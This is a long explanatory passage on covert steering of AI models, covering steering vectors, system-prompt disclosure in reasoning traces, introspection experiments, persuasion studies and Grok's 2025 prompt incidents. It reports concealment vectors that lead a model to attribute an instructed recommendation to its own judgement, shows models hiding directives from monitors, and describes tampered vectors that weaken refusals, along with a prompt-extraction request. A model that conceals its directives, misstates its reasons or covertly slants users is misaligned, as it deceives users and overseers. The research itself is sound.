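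The condition for steering need not depend on what the user writes. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume a detector that flags behaviour such as an unusually large number of queries in a short time, which a user cannot change by arguing. Spreading the queries over several accounts would get around it, as with AdvGuard. In their simulations, the defence did little unless it caught well over half of the attacker's queries, so a provider would have to make the detector sensitive. They leave the effect on wrongly flagged customers to future work. These customers would get digressions and jargon instead of a normal answer, and nobody would tell them why, because the defence is meant to be covert.

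## What a model says about instructions and steering

A model with a rule in its context window can talk about the rule as well as follow it. If a customer asks about cheaper kettles, Alder Kitchen's assistant might reply, "I've been asked not to mention other shops, but here are our offers." The answer reads awkwardly, and the customer learns of a policy the shop would rather keep quiet. A self-report is anything a model says about its own instructions, state or reasons. Advocates of steering expect self-reports like this one to stop when the deployer removes the rule from the context window, because the model has no instructions left to mention.

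### How prompts get into the answer

In one example from the override tests on twenty formatting rules, Gemma-3-27B was given 200 invented exchanges that broke a rule against capital letters, then a request for gift-wrapping instructions in capitals, and finally the rule itself. Its reply began with a statement that it understood and would keep to lowercase, even if that made the answer less direct. It then copied out the request and added that, "as instructed", it would not use capitals. The researchers describe this as common when the rule comes after the user's message, though they print only one example and give no rate. It probably happens because the rule then looks like the user's latest message, and models tend to acknowledge a request before carrying it out.

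Reasoning models have more opportunity to mention their instructions, because they write out a reasoning trace before the answer. Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026), in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, studied these traces in eight openly released models. They wrote 100 pairs of system prompts, in which one prompt had a harmless directive and the other a harmful one. In one pair, a financial adviser had to favour either a standard retirement fund or a risky portfolio of very few stocks. Every prompt also banned phrases such as "based on my instructions". Each model answered the same user question four times under each prompt in a pair.

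A keyword detector counted a trace as a disclosure if the trace mentioned the instructions or the ban. On a sample of 120 human-labelled traces, the detector found 72% of the disclosures and had no false positives, so the disclosure rates below are probably too low. The table also shows how often a second language model, used as a monitor, flagged a possible hidden directive after reading only the trace.

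| Model | Keyword disclosure, harmless directive | Keyword disclosure, harmful directive | Monitor suspicion, no directive | Monitor suspicion, harmless directive | Monitor suspicion, harmful directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5% | 80.5% | 75.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8% | 40.5% | 58.0% | 75.0% | 99.0% |
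| Qwen3-32B | 34.2% | 47.2% | 19.0% | 69.0% | 99.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 32.1% | 37.1% | 42.5% | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 64.0% | 94.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.0% | 7.8% | 65.0% | 59.0% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.2% | 7.5% | 45.5% | 54.0% | 93.0% |

The ban caused some of the disclosures it was meant to prevent. For example, Qwen3-14B's trace included a reminder to avoid "any of the forbidden phrases". When a deployer adds an order to keep quiet about the prompt, that order is one more instruction the model can disclose.

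Shi and colleagues measure selective disclosure as

ICG = P(disclosure | harmful directive) − P(disclosure | harmless directive)

For Qwen3-14B this difference is 13.9 percentage points (43.4% − 29.5%). The average for five models is 8.2 points, but Shi and colleagues grouped those five because they had shown the pattern, so the average overstates how general it is. After correction for testing eight models, only Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B individually show a reliable difference.

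A directive's conflict with the model's role seems to cause suspicion more than its harm does. The researchers added harmful directives that suited the role and harmless ones that did not. Poor fit with the role predicted the monitor's suspicion, while harm had no clear effect of its own. The researchers had trouble writing directives that were both very harmful and a natural fit, so the experiment did not fully separate the two causes. Still, the result suggests that Alder Kitchen's assistant would follow, with little comment, a rule to recommend the shop's own kettles, since shop assistants normally do that.

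A trace can also reveal a directive without mentioning it. The monitor identified the specific directive in 82% of the harmful traces that the keyword detector had not flagged. The rate was only 12% when it guessed at a directive for traces written without one, so it was not simply describing whatever the assistant recommended. When it was given only final answers, its success rate on matched cases fell from 81% to 58%. The monitor is less useful for deciding whether a directive exists, because it reported a directive in 87.5% of the Kimi traces that had none.

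### Steering away the mentions

Shi and colleagues also built a vector for concealment by averaging over 40 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that included an order to hide the directive and one that didn't. They added the vector to MiniMax-M2.5's activations as the model wrote, scaling it to the length of each activation. The directive stayed in the prompt throughout, so the vector only had to stop the model from mentioning it.

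Keyword disclosures appeared in 43.8% of traces with the coefficient at −0.5, 37.5% without steering and 21.9% at +0.5. The monitor's suspicion hardly changed, at 92.5%, 94.4% and 91.9% respectively. The vector reduced the use of disclosure keywords but not the signs that the model was working towards a fixed conclusion. Shi and colleagues report no significant change in how often the model obeyed the directive. However, obedience to harmful directives fell from 88% to 69% between −0.5 and +0.5, and the sample was too small to rule out a real loss.

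The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-14B, where disclosure fell from 7.5% without steering to 6.5% at +1.0. A random vector of the same size raised it to 12.5%, which suggests that the steering vector's direction mattered, not just the disturbance it caused.

A system vector like SysVec goes further, because it leaves no directive in the context that could appear in the trace. But the model may still reason towards the shop's products every time, and a monitor could notice that pattern. A separate question is whether a steered model reports the steering itself, which researchers have tested by steering models and asking them.

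### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known steered model constantly drew attention to the feature steering it. In May 2024, Anthropic researchers found millions of features in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. They fixed this feature at a high value and let the public talk to the resulting model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) distinguished this method from fine-tuning and from a system prompt telling the model to pretend it was a bridge.

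According to UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), the model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in every output. When Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it to name a pet pelican, it first suggested "Golden Gate". The model explained that the name would suit the bird's striking orange colour, but it actually suggested the name because Anthropic had turned up a feature.

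Golden Gate Claude shows that removing instructions from the context window doesn't guarantee discretion. Anyone who talked to the model for a minute could tell it was fixated on the Golden Gate Bridge, partly because Anthropic wanted this to be obvious. A deployer who wanted a discreet assistant would steer more weakly and towards something less conspicuous.

### Asking a model whether it notices

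Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models could report steering directly. Anthropic had announced the results in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by recording the model's activations after a request to talk about the word, then subtracting the average activations for other words. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one, but added a vector in only some of the trials.

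A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before using the word. The order matters because a model that has already written about constellations can infer from its own text that something is steering it toward them. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

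The vectors did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, so they were not just biasing it toward yes. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract words such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger to get any response, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100.

Some failures were more revealing than the successes. With a vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. With a vector for "amphitheaters" at a late layer, it began a denial, accidentally wrote the word, remarked "wait, that's odd", and changed its answer. In the second case, the model seems to have noticed the problem at least partly by reading its own output, like Llama-3.3-70B when it restarted its off-topic answers.

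These prompts told the model that someone might be steering it, which a shop would not do. Lindsey also asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. It said yes in 20% of trials without a vector and 42% of trials with one, but only 2 of 50 answers in the steered trials suggested awareness of the injected concept.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a customer learns by asking. Suppose that one in ten assistants is steered, and that all of them answer as Opus 4.1 did. By Bayes' rule, the probability of steering after a denial is

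P(steered | no) = (0.1 × 0.58) / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.80) ≈ 0.07

If the model answers yes, the same calculation gives about 0.19. The customer started at 0.10, so they learn little from either answer. They may learn even less with a commercial vector, because Lindsey injected words unrelated to the conversation, whereas a vector that keeps a shop assistant on the shop's own products fits what the assistant is already doing.

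Opus 4.1 is now several versions old, and later models may do better. Lindsey found that the two most capable Claude models in the tests performed best, but capability did not strongly predict performance among the others.

### What the replications found

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report that models detected injected steering at moderate rates, with no false positives, across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model spoke as the assistant it was trained to be. They conclude that this ability comes mostly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They find that some features respond to the disturbance, while others act as gates that produce "no" by default. The model reports an injection only when the evidence is strong enough to shut the gates. A denial may therefore mean that the model picked up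 some sign of the steering, but too little to change its usual answer.

Models are better at noticing an injection than at identifying what was injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open models. The models often detected that something was wrong but misidentified the concept, typically naming a common, concrete word such as "apple". A customer who got such an answer from Alder Kitchen's assistant would learn that something had disturbed it but would be misinformed about what.

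Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the reports are about steering at all. In Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" and "something here is unusual" were always both true or both false, so a correct answer could not show which one the model had detected. Singh and colleagues added trials without steering in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept.

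Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B passed the original test, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms, but they often described the obsessive prompt as an injection too. When given a separate option for manipulation by text, Llama still mostly chose injection and performed near chance, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers conclude that success in the original test could come from a general sensitivity to irregularity. They do not claim that the models lack introspection. They could not test the Claude models because people outside Anthropic cannot steer them.

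The criticism matters to a user even if the model's report is honest, because "something seems unusual" could refer to a vector, a strange system prompt, or the user's own message. Only the vector controls the model without any text to read.

Detection also depends on what the vector represents. An independent researcher steered Gemma-3-27B towards three words at many layers and strengths. In each detection trial, the researcher made the model begin by saying that it had noticed an injected thought, then checked whether it named the right word. The model named "garlic" in over 90% of trials at nearly every setting that clearly affected its writing. For "silk", one setting strongly affected its writing and left its answers coherent, but the model never named the word. Qwen3-32B named the right word once in 14,040 trials, although the steering barely affected its writing. With only three words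 and wide margins of error, these results can't be used to predict the detection rate for any other vector. They do suggest that a deployer could search for settings that change the answers without the model reporting anything.

### Training a model to notice

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to identify injected concepts, which Lindsey's models did unreliably. They fine-tuned seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 500 concepts, using LoRA adapters. Half of the steering examples contained a concept vector for the model to identify. The rest included clean inputs, random noise, and cases where the prompt suggested a different concept from the one injected.

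Their theory treats detection as picking a signal out of noise. The strength of the signal is

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how much activations normally vary in each direction. If v has length one and points along a direction in which activations usually vary by 4 units, the formula reduces to α/4. A coefficient of 2 gives a signal of 0.5, which is easily lost in ordinary variation, while a coefficient of 12 gives 3. The theory therefore predicts a fairly sharp threshold. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was 0% at a coefficient of 0.5, 56% at 1, and 94% at 2.

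The table gives detection rates for 121 concepts that were not in the training data. The last two columns come from a separate test in which a vector pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer to a factual question.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Steered to wrong answer, before | Steered to wrong answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
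| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

None of the trained models reported steering on clean inputs in the main test. In further tests that moved the injection to different positions in Gemma's input, the false positive rate was 4% to 6%.

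All five models that took the factual test became easier to steer after training, partly because strong steering makes an untrained model write nonsense, which doesn't count as the chosen wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent and often gave the wrong answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also think that the model's report and its answer depend on separate computations, so a model can detect the steering without correcting for it.

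The training did other damage. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1% before. Gemma's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Running the adapter at 90% strength kept detection intact but raised arithmetic accuracy only to 33.2%.

The trained models learned from vectors made by averaging, and they recognised other vectors only if these pointed in a similar direction. Their detection rate was 91% for vectors from one common alternative method and 1% for vectors from another. A system vector comes from a training procedure that was not tested, so the high rates may not apply to it. A deployer who wanted to avoid detection could also choose a method the model had not learned to recognise.

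### A denial the model has no reason to doubt

Suppose a customer asks Alder Kitchen's assistant whether someone has told it not to mention other shops. If the shop used a system prompt, the instruction is in the context window, and the assistant can say yes, say that it can't discuss its instructions, or lie. If the shop used a steering vector instead, the context window contains no such instruction. The assistant can then answer no without contradicting anything it has read, and the answer is even true if "told" means told in words. The customer is still misled, because the shop has arranged for the assistant to leave out its competitors.

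The customer might then ask why the assistant recommended only Alder's kettles. It will probably give a reason, perhaps that it knows this range best. One of Lindsey's experiments shows how steering can affect such explanations. Opus 4.1 was asked to read a sentence and give the word that came to mind, but the researchers forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked afterwards whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. If the researchers had added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the forced reply, the model more often claimed the word as its own choice and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector after the forced reply had no similar effect.

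The model apparently judged what it had intended partly from its earlier activations. Steering changes those activations, so it can alter both the behaviour and the evidence the model uses to explain it.

A concealment vector can replace a true explanation with a false one even when the instruction behind the model's answer is in its context. Shi and colleagues gave MiniMax-M2.5 a system prompt telling it to recommend a fictional cryptocurrency. Without steering, the model's trace attributed the recommendation to the system prompt. With their concealment vector, the trace attributed it to the model's role as a financial adviser, so a reader would mistake an instructed recommendation for professional judgement.

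### What developers' rules cover

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec allow a model to keep a deployer's instructions confidential, but the model must decline openly and must not give the user false information about them. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude may also decline to share its system prompt, but it should not lie about itself or its reasoning, and it should assert only what it believes to be true.

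These rules suit a written prompt, because the model has the text and can distinguish declining to reveal it from lying about it. They also cover steering vectors, since a false account of the model's reasons is false whatever caused it. But a model can apply the rules only to what it has some information about, so a steered model that denies having instructions may be following both documents as well as it can. The deployer could correct the denial, but an honesty rule for models does not bind deployers. If Alder Kitchen steers another developer's openly released model on its own servers, neither document applies to that model.

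The shop could give the assistant the missing information by adding one sentence to the context: "Your answers are steered away from naming other shops; say so if a customer asks." The assistant could then answer the customer truthfully. But customers could extract this sentence like any other text in the context, and the assistant might mention it when nobody had asked.

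## How undisclosed steering could influence users

A deployer who steers a model and leaves out such a sentence is practising undisclosed steering. This may do little harm on Alder Kitchen's own website, since few customers expect a shop's assistant to send them to a rival. It may do more harm in a general-purpose assistant, because people who ask it which kettle to buy, or what a new law would do, may well assume that nobody has paid for the answer.

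### How a small push changes a recommendation

To favour a product with a vector, the operator of an assistant could build the vector from answers that recommend the product and answers that recommend something else. A vector for a political party, or for a way of framing an issue, would need different examples but the same arithmetic. A logit policy can get a similar result at the end of the computation. It multiplies each token's probability by exp(λs), then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

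P′(w) = P(w) · exp(λs(w)) / Σ_u P(u) · exp(λs(u))

Here P(w) is the model's own probability for token w, s(w) is the score the policy gives it, and λ sets the strength of the steering. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score changes nothing after the rescaling.

Weak steering with a vector has the same form. In the approximation that Venkatesh and Kurapath use, adding αv changes the logits by αJv. Before the rescaling, this multiplies the probability of token w by exp(α(Jv)_w), where (Jv)_w is the entry of Jv for w. The operator sets the scores directly in a logit policy, but the scores from a vector depend on the network and differ from one question to the next.

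Suppose Alder Kitchen pays the operator of a general-purpose assistant to promote its kettle over two rivals, Birch and Cedar. The assistant normally recommends the three with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the operator wants 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Camargo shows that a logit policy can reach any target Q by setting

λs(w) = ln(Q(w) / P(w))

provided the model already gives some probability to every option in the target.

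| Kettle | Before | After | Log ratio λs | Recommendations per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.223 | 400,000 → 500,000 |
| Birch | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.154 | 350,000 → 300,000 |
| Cedar | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.223 | 250,000 → 200,000 |

The policy changes 100,000 recommendations per million questions. In general, the share changed is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ½ Σ|Q(w) − P(w)|, which here is 0.10. A cruder policy that only raised Alder's score, by 0.405, would also bring Alder's probability to 0.50 and leave the rivals at about 0.29 and 0.21.

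The example shows why one customer can't notice the policy. Alder's kettle was already the most common recommendation, so a customer who gets it can't know whether she would have got it without the policy. An auditor who collected thousands of answers might notice the shift. The example is simplified in that it treats each recommendation as a single choice, whereas a real product name usually has several tokens and the rest of the answer has to lead up to it.

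### Probability Placement

Camargo's name for this kind of arrangement, introduced in August 2026, is Probability Placement. It means that an undisclosed commercial policy changes what a seemingly neutral assistant is likely to say. Camargo distinguishes it from token auctions, an earlier proposal by Dütting and colleagues in which advertisers openly bid to influence the wording of generated advertisements. Probability Placement can work along four dimensions:

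- Entity selection: the assistant names Alder's kettle more often, or names it first.
- Attribute association: it describes the kettle with favourable words, such as "reliable", more often.
- Comparative salience: it mentions that a rival's kettle is noisy but leaves out that Alder's is noisy too.
- Recommendation persistence: it keeps favouring Alder when the customer rephrases the question.

Undisclosed steering could influence users without any false statements, including on political topics. Camargo gives the example of a question about regulation. One answer might stress consumer protection and accountability, while another might stress compliance costs and lost flexibility, and both could be accurate. A policy that made the second kind of answer more common would be harder to spot than an outright ban on the first, because both kinds would still appear.

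The operator can also vary the steering strength, λ, by user. In Camargo's illustration, it sets λ low for people it expects to resist the message and high for those it expects to be receptive. With the scores from the kettle example, a λ of 0.5 gives Alder's kettle a probability of 0.45, and a λ of 2 gives it 0.60. Two customers could therefore ask the same question and face different odds without either knowing.

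Researchers have built parts of such a system for more benign purposes. *SteerX* (2025) derives steering directions from a user's past requests and responses to fit the model to that person's preferences. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) points out that people's preferences can be strong, weak or opposed, and that an adjustable steering strength suits all three. It explores interfaces that let users control the steering. In Camargo's scenario, the steering is also personalized, but the operator controls it.

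A research proposal for chatbot advertising comes closer to the commercial version. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, imagine a shopping mall's food court where restaurants pay to influence a chatbot's suggestions. Each restaurant i has a strength level s_i, from 0, which excludes it, up to a maximum that produces openly promotional language. The platform looks for the combination of levels s that maximises

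W(s) = E[ Σ_i V_i + V_U ]

where V_i is the value of the answer to restaurant i, V_U is its value to the user, and E is the average over users and possible answers. Each restaurant pays for what its presence costs the others. If everyone else would get a total value of 10 without it and 8 with it, it pays 2. The platform searches for the best levels in advance, for instance every hour, then keeps them fixed until the next search. A steering coefficient would be one natural way to set such a level.

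Liu and colleagues include the user's satisfaction in the total because pushy answers annoy people. Even an operator who cares only about revenue has a reason to avoid pushy answers, since annoyed users leave. Commercial pressure may therefore favour a mild slant, which is harder for users to notice.

Camargo's paper is conceptual and reports no known case of Probability Placement. Camargo says explicitly that it shows what is technically feasible, and does not establish that any major provider secretly steers its models for commercial or political ends. Liu and colleagues' work is also a proposal rather than a deployment. In the political domain, *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), which uses vectors for what it calls censorship steering, is a research project too. None of this work documents a company, party or government secretly steering a public assistant. This is weak evidence that nobody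 has done it, because a leak or a lawsuit would be more likely than a technical paper to expose a covert campaign.

### How far a covert slant moves people

The evidence on how a slanted assistant affects its users is much better. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks. Each participant picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

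| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

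A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored 0. When the model concealed its aim, only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias.

Concealment reduced the model's influence by about 20 percentage points, because the model described the sponsored books less enthusiastically and treated the others more fairly. The model's persuasion rate was still 18 points higher than the search page's. The warning and labels did not change people's choices by a statistically significant amount.

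The models' tactics resemble Camargo's third dimension. The two tactics most strongly linked to users choosing the sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. The models nearly always praised the sponsored book, so the analysis provides little evidence about the effect of praise. Because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, the links don't prove that these tactics caused the choices.

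Participants could exchange their book for a $1 bonus, and those a model had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions and by a non-significant 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. Only 30% to 39% of participants, depending on the condition, had kept their book at first, but most of them still kept it after learning about the promotion. People might choose a mortgage or a medical treatment more carefully than an eBook, since a disappointing eBook does little harm. But a real advertiser would match products to customers instead of promoting books at random, which could make the persuasion more effective.

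Moving sponsored books to the front of the list made no significant difference compared with the search page, but persuasive wording made a large difference. The policy in the kettle example, which changes 100,000 recommendations per million, might therefore change far fewer purchases if it affects only which name comes up and not the descriptions.

Users can sometimes protect themselves by changing how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when the operator gently nudged them towards it. It repeats the test on twelve models and adds four messages that an ordinary user could send to counter the nudge. The most effective message cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero on two from OpenAI.

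These models were following a written nudge. The override tests with formatting rules suggest that a vector's effect might be harder for such a message to override, but nobody has shown this for sponsored recommendations. A table that lists the price of every flight could also help, because it lets the user see that the recommended one costs twice as much, however the operator produced the recommendation.

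Political opinions also shifted in an experiment with writing assistants that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2026. The researchers had 2,582 people write short essays on public issues, and some of these people used an assistant that suggested slanted phrases as they typed. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the methods.

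In the first study, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Showing people a list of the same arguments before they wrote had a smaller effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions, so reading suggestions may be enough to change people's views.

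The second study, with 1,097 people, recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance and covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Users' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not. Most users called the assistant reasonable and balanced. Telling them it was biased, either before or after they used it, did not reduce the shift. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the opinions may have drifted back within weeks.

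### What these experiments say about steering

These studies mostly used written prompts to slant the answers, so they show how slanted answers affect people, not that anyone uses steering to produce them. The same text should have the same effect whether a prompt or a vector produced it, but it is less certain that a vector can produce equally persuasive text. In the shopping experiment, the sponsored books changed with every search, so the model needed a new list each time. A fixed vector can favour a brand that appeared in its training examples, but it can't follow a changing list. A logit policy could use a new list for each search, though it would be less able to tailor an argument to each book.

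Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested steering on people in a large study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a vector that makes Llama-3.1-70B friendlier and more personal, then varied its strength from −1 to +1 to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They chose a vector over a prompt because its strength is more reliable and participants can't override it as easily with their own instructions.

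In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation. On scales from 0 to 100, daily users of the warmer versions felt 10.3 points more understood than users of the colder ones, and 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. They did not find the model more helpful. At first they rated it 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, while their sadness when conversations ended had grown. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

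Versions that the vector made moderately warm were the most appealing and created the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off. A company that wanted attached users could run a similar experiment and pick the setting that created the most attachment. The trial was about companionship, so it does not show whether a vector could influence purchases or votes as much.

### Influence the deployer does not intend

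Alder Kitchen could also affect its customers unintentionally, for example if it downloads a vector that someone else has tampered with. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that small changes to the example texts used to create a shared vector can give it a second, hidden effect. The vector still had its advertised effect, such as making the model answer in French or in lower-case letters, but it also weakened the model's refusals.

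The researchers tested eight combinations of model and behaviour, using two open models. With the tampered vectors, between 20% and 55% of harmful requests succeeded, depending on the combination. With clean vectors, the rate was below 11% in seven of the eight. A user who recomputed the vector from the published examples would get a perfect match, because the tampering is in the examples themselves, which still read naturally.

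The best defence in the tests removed the part of the vector that points in the direction that weakens refusals. It eliminated about 82% of the difference between tampered and clean vectors without harming ordinary behaviour. This works because researchers know which direction to remove. The study did not cover hidden commercial or political preferences, but a shop checking for one would first have to guess which brand or party the vector favoured.

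A steered model can also pass a bias on to other models, since developers often train new models on text that existing ones have written. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, steered a teacher model towards a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of three-digit numbers, discarding any that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student, an unsteered copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these sequences. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it picked the teacher's favourite more often than a student trained on numbers from an unsteered model did.

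Numbers can carry a preference because many continuations of a random sequence are about equally good. A slight push in the teacher's activations can then decide which number comes next, and over thousands of sequences these choices form a pattern. To see what the student had absorbed, Morgulis and Hewitt computed

s = cos(average of (h_after − h_before), v)

where h_before and h_after are the student's activations before and after fine-tuning, v is the teacher's steering vector, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The student's activations had moved towards v, mostly at the layers where the researchers had steered the teacher.

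The vector passed on preferences more reliably than a system prompt, which had a meaningful effect on only one of the four small open models. But results varied between repeated runs, and some models largely resisted. Training made whole statements, such as "AI is superior to humans", more probable, but the student still rarely produced them. A brand preference may be more like the animal preference, and a political position more like the statements, but the experiments tested neither.

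The risk is therefore modest so far, and it mainly concerns developers who train a model on the output of a steered version of the same model. These developers could search the training data for the brand's name and find nothing, because the data contains only numbers.

### What steering adds to prompts, training and retrieval

A company can slant an assistant without steering it. A paragraph in the system prompt was enough to make leading models sell sponsored books. Retrieval, which adds documents from a search to the context, can favour one supplier simply by selecting that supplier's pages. Training can also slant an assistant. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones behaved more as if they wanted a relationship with the user. The median model from 2025 was about as warm as the model they steered with a vector at a strength of 0.28,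 although its developer had not applied that vector.

A rule about steering alone would miss most of the ways companies could secretly influence people. But steering has some practical advantages for a company that wants to do this. One is lower cost, because prompts and retrieved documents take up tokens, while a vector or a logit policy does not. Camargo rates the extra computation for vectors and logit policies as low to moderate. The saving on a short prompt would be small, so cost matters most to an operator that serves many advertisers or needs long instructions.

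The operator can also switch steering on and off quickly. They could raise λ in the week before an election and set it back to 0 afterwards, without retraining the model or changing its name. A written prompt is just as quick to replace, so this speed is mainly an advantage over training.

Adjusting the strength for each user is harder with words than with a steering vector. An operator can write "recommend Alder gently" for one customer and "recommend Alder strongly" for another, but it has little control over how much stronger the second version is. In a preliminary test with 297 people, Kirk and colleagues found that the model's friendliness rose linearly with the vector's strength, with no significant loss of coherence. Other vectors, including SysVec's, are less predictable, and some have the opposite effect on certain inputs, so a careless operator might make some customers less interested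 in the product it meant to promote.

Steering's main advantage for secrecy is that there is no text for a leaker to copy. An instruction to promote certain products and hide the fact would embarrass a company if leaked, and Yang and colleagues extracted the prompts from most of the applications they tested by sending the right messages. Any reader could understand a leaked prompt, but a journalist given a steering vector would have a few thousand numbers and would need the right model, and someone able to run it, to find out what they do. The examples used to build the vector, or the emails ordering it, would be much better evidence if the company had kept them.

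## What outsiders can find out about a control they cannot read

Users and journalists have exposed several hidden instructions by getting a model to repeat them. The best-known cases involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X. Its prompt changed several times in 2025, and outsiders could often connect a change in its answers with a particular sentence in the prompt. They would have had much less evidence if xAI had used a vector instead of a prompt.

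### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, an X user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on the platform and told it to print all the instructions it followed to answer. According to eWeek, Grok's list included a rule to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the rule was real. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He added that Musk had played no part and that xAI had removed the rule once people pointed it out.

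Babuschkin said the episode showed the value of keeping prompts open. But The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump, gets briefly censored* (2025) points out that the same prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this instruction only kept the prompt's text from appearing in answers by accident.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. These included questions about a baseball player's salary and the renaming of a streaming service, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that Grok told users its creators at xAI had instructed it to accept the claim.

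The answers stopped within hours. xAI then announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

The prompts that xAI publishes for Grok may be incomplete. After Grok gave antisemitic answers in July, xAI published an explanation that quoted a sentence from the prompt telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison could not find that sentence in the published history of Grok's prompts. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically, because its manual process was clearly missing some.

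### What a leaked prompt leaves open

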